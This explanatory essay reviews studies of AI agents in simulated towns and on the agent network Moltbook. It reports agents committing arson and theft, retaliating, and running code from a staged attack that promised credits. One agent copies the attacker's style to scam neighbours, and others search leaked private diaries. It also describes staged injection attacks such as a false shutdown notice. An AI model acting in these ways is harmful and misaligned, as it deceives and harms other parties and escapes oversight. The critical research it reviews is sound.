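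The company's paper lists Mira and Flora's fires under the mixed town, and its announcement identifies Mira as the agent that voted for removal. These details are easy to confuse because both agents ran on Gemini and every town had a Mira and a Flora.

According to Infobae's *En un experimento fallido, dos agentes de IA se 'enamoraron'* (2026), other agents had responded to the fires with a law that let a 70% majority permanently remove an agent. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, describing this in a diary entry as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The announcement presents the vote as a milestone, but it happened in only one run. Rehm's fishery experiments also showed that a few sentences in a prompt can greatly change how often models vote to remove themselves.

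### Does conduct spread between models?

Emergence AI's main claim about the mixed town is that agents pick up norms from those around them. The paper compares the share of each model's actions that broke a rule in the two settings:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

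The announcement emphasises the last row and warns that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. But the 0.04% consists of three actions by one agent, Kade, who threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. Flora had already burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. The other Claude agent broke no rules.

Kade's behaviour looks more like punishment than imitation. Agents could file complaints at a police station, but none of the language models running the town in the background dealt with crime. The victim of a fire could retaliate or try to persuade most of the town to act. Kade retaliated, which added three violations to the experiment's count. Kade had also broken no rules in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, but at the mixed-town rate we would expect only 1.3 violations in that many actions, and none about a quarter of the time.

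Grok's rate fell much further, and toward better behaviour. Grok agents may have followed a calmer majority. They may also have had less reason to fight back, since in the Grok town one punch or theft often led to another. Jobs may explain part of the fall too, because the mixed town gave its three Grok agents particular jobs, while the Grok town's average covers all ten. Some jobs came with much more aggressive instructions than others. The "conflict mediator", for instance, was told to manufacture conflict, if necessary through "physical confrontations". A Gemini agent had that job in the mixed town.

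The model doesn't fully explain the violations either. Of the 237 in the paper's breakdown, Flora committed 114 and Mira 102, but the third Gemini agent, the conflict mediator, committed only three. Whatever the cause, the crime wave had at least as much to do with those two agents as with the model all three shared.

Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The paper suggests that the population may have developed some restraint, but the deaths of seven of the ten agents, reported in the announcement, are a simpler explanation.

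### Eight more towns

Emergence AI began a second experiment on 29 June 2026, with newer models and eight towns. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the researchers left the agents alone for a few days and then staged three attacks. On the fourth day, they sent messages that promised free credits to agents that ran some code. On the tenth, they sent a false notice, supposedly from the town hall, that human lawmakers planned to shut down advanced AI, including the town. On the thirteenth, they gave the agents a search tool that let them read one another's private diaries and told them it came from a hack.

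Agents often recognised an attack and fell for it anyway. In the Gemini 3.5 Flash town, one agent identified the first attack within minutes and others warned the community, but all ten agents still encountered it. One used the code to raise its own balance and burned down the bank three days later. The agent that had identified the attack later copied the attacker's style to get credits from its neighbours.

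Correcting a falsehood was no easier. Agents in the DeepSeek town established within three hours that no shutdown law existed. Over the next five days, agents there kept referring to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them from the agent that had published the correction.

The GPT-5.5 town did better with the diaries. Six minutes after the tool appeared, an agent publicly promised not to search other agents' notes for blackmail material. Another offered two credits for proof that anyone had used leaked material in a vote or decision. Agents there ran 11 searches, all to find out what had leaked about the tool itself. In the Gemini town, nine agents ran 185 searches, 140 of them by one agent. The GPT agents' promise and reward resemble a norm and a sanction, but we can't tell whether they restrained anyone, because agents running on that model might not have searched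 the diaries anyway.

All eight towns also developed slang. In each, one agent began to use an expression and the others adopted it within days. Agents in the GPT town, for example, used "clean null" for a search that had demonstrably found nothing, and the term appeared 863 times. The naming game produced the same result in a much simpler setting, and in both cases no agent had anything to gain by refusing to use the new term.

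Shared practices can undermine rules just as easily. In the July 2026 intrusion that Törnberg describes, OpenAI's test agents had developed their conventions over an unauthorised channel.

### What the towns cannot show

Emergence AI says it ran each of the first five configurations "several times" and saw the same overall pattern each time, but it doesn't say how many runs each town had. It reports figures from only one run per town, which the researchers chose as representative. The paper therefore makes no statistical claims about how the models rank and calls its observations illustrations.

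The comparison also provides little evidence about institutions, because the researchers varied only the model and kept enforcement the same everywhere. They didn't compare towns with and without someone to investigate complaints, or with and without an arson tool. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the bans on violence, theft and arson were closer to norms than to rules. The punching tool's description, for instance, warned that assault "may result in consequences", but nobody had the job of imposing any.

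The instructions also conflicted. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to do so, but also said that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime, to be used only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that tends to play a dramatic character might take that as a suggestion. The towns therefore measured how each model handled conflicting instructions, and it may behave differently under a clear prohibition.

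Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*), concludes in its announcement that training cannot reliably keep agents within limits and that future systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software that provably blocks forbidden actions. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because, as Qubit notes, it sells services based on the same logic.

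That interest doesn't make the conclusion wrong. It is the familiar argument for regimentation, and the second experiment partly supports it, since agents that recognised an attack still ran the code. But neither experiment included a town with such protection. Removing the arson tool would obviously prevent arson, but a buyer would need to know how much useful work the protection blocks and whether agents find other ways to do the same harm. Only comparing towns with and without it could answer that.

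### Counting runs instead of agents

Agents in the same town affect one another, so five towns of ten agents do not provide 50 independent observations. If one agent starts a fight, for example, the others may retaliate for days.

Suppose a researcher tests a penalty for theft by comparing two towns of ten agents, only one of which has the penalty. One agent steals in the town with the penalty, and nine steal in the town without it. The penalty appears to work, because a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons if all 20 agents had acted independently.

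Now suppose that the penalty has no effect but that theft spreads by retaliation. In half of all runs, an early theft sets off the others and nine agents steal. In the other half, only one does. If a town with the penalty is compared with a town without it, there is a one-in-four chance that only one agent steals in the first and nine steal in the second. The result that looked like a one-in-1,000 event would therefore occur in a quarter of comparisons, even though the penalty does nothing.

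Statisticians express this with the correlation ρ between members of the same group. A group of m agents provides about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. In the example, ρ is 0.6, so a town of ten is worth about 1.6 independent agents. A town of 1,000 with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7. Making the town larger hardly helps, so the researcher has to run more towns.

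Even if theft spread in all three runs without the penalty and in none of the three with it, a perfect split in one direction or the other would have a 10% chance of arising by luck, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three give a perfect split. With four runs under each rule, the chance falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%. Four runs per rule is therefore the minimum that could pass the usual 5% threshold in this test, and a less clear result would require more runs.

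The same problem arises when researchers count actions. The first classification of the Claude town flagged 29 deceptive actions, but the paper reports that these came from about six episodes, because one false claim sent to five neighbours counted as five actions. Emergence AI could make its case much stronger by publishing the outcome of every run. If five out of five Grok towns collapsed and five out of five Claude towns survived, for example, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

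### Moltbook: a society outside the laboratory

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote on one another's contributions, and earn a reputation score called karma. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million registered agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Most of these agents also do other work, such as coding or managing someone's calendar, so Moltbook is closer to real use than a simulated town is.

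The most direct evidence about norms is in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), which examined posts containing instructions for other agents. Such posts were common, and those with potentially risky instructions were more likely than the others to attract replies that enforced a norm, for instance by warning against the action. The paper interprets this as an early form of social regulation without central moderation.

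It is unclear whether the replies express a norm of the community. Developers train language models to warn people about risky instructions, so an agent might post the same warning even if it had never seen another agent do so. On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on what members expect of one another. A researcher could test for such expectations by showing the same models the same risky post, once with earlier replies that approve of it and once with earlier replies that object, and checking whether the models' own replies differ.

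A warning also works only if it changes what other agents do. The study had no records of what agents did after reading a post, and it recommends collecting them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that warnings have much effect, because it found that agents on Moltbook adapted very little to those they interacted with. Votes are an even weaker means of correction, because most posts get few or no upvotes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which a tenth of the posts received almost 97% of all upvotes.

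### Who wrote the posts?

People influence what is posted on Moltbook, although the site's rules reserve posting for agents and several of these studies describe it as a society without people. An agent registers with a digital key and doesn't have to be linked to a human operator. The owner can tell the agent what to post, and a person with a key can post directly. The security company Wiz, in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), found an exposed database that listed about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents. Wiz also found that people could easily post as agents.

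Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous posts from those influenced by people. OpenClaw, the software behind many of the agents, wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent acting on its own tends to post on a steady rhythm. Irregular gaps suggest that a person stepped in. Li traced six widely reported episodes, including ones in which agents appeared to found a religion or declare hostility to humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and three began with accounts whose timing pointed to human involvement.

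Timing is only indirect evidence of autonomy. An owner can write instructions once and let the agent post on schedule for weeks, and an autonomous agent may post irregularly because it has other work. We can still distinguish posts written by a person, posts an agent wrote on request, and posts an agent wrote with no specific prompting. Only the third kind is good evidence of how agents behave on their own, and most of the dramatic posts that made Moltbook famous can't be shown to be of that kind. The ordinary warnings under risky posts are more likely to be unprompted, because few owners would bother to write them, but the study of those warnings did not verify this.

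Moltbook is also a single run. Its 2.8 million agents share one site, one set of rules and one history, so we don't know whether a second Moltbook would develop the same habits.

### Longer records

In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents have limited lifespans and must compete for resources, but the texts and other artifacts they create can outlast them. By observing the agents over a long period, researchers can follow an idea or rule from its author to later agents that never met the author.

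The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage has run in public since April 2025, gives models from several companies their own computers, a shared chat and open-ended goals. In its first month, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. The project helps observers notice problems that take weeks to appear, such as agents repeating one another's mistakes. But Sage has changed the models and goals, and visitors could at first talk to the agents, so the Village is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

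### Do simulated societies predict anything?

A convincing simulation of a town may reveal little about any real group. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed social simulations built on language models and found that validation was often weak. Many researchers judged whether the agents' behaviour looked believable, which is a weak test for models trained to produce plausible text. Older simulations used explicit rules that a critic could inspect and change one at a time. The rules a language model follows are hidden, and the model may also have learned the expected result from its training data.

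Supporters have replied with evidence that simulations can be accurate. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The agents predicted their subjects' answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, argues that researchers can address the known problems and meanwhile use simulations for the more modest purpose of pilot studies.

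Park's result is strong evidence about individual survey answers, but it doesn't show that a thousand such agents living together would behave like a thousand people. Bin Tareaf's comparisons with human data addressed group behaviour more directly, and only convention formation matched the human results well.

This criticism only partly applies to Emergence World because it studies AI agents, which do not have to resemble people. However, its setting still has to resemble the places where companies use such agents. The simulation includes romantic partners, an arson tool and instructions to stay influential, which few companies give their agents. To test whether a simulated town is a good guide to real deployments, researchers could use it to predict how often agents with the same model will misuse their tools in one, publish the prediction, and then compare it with the deployment's logs.
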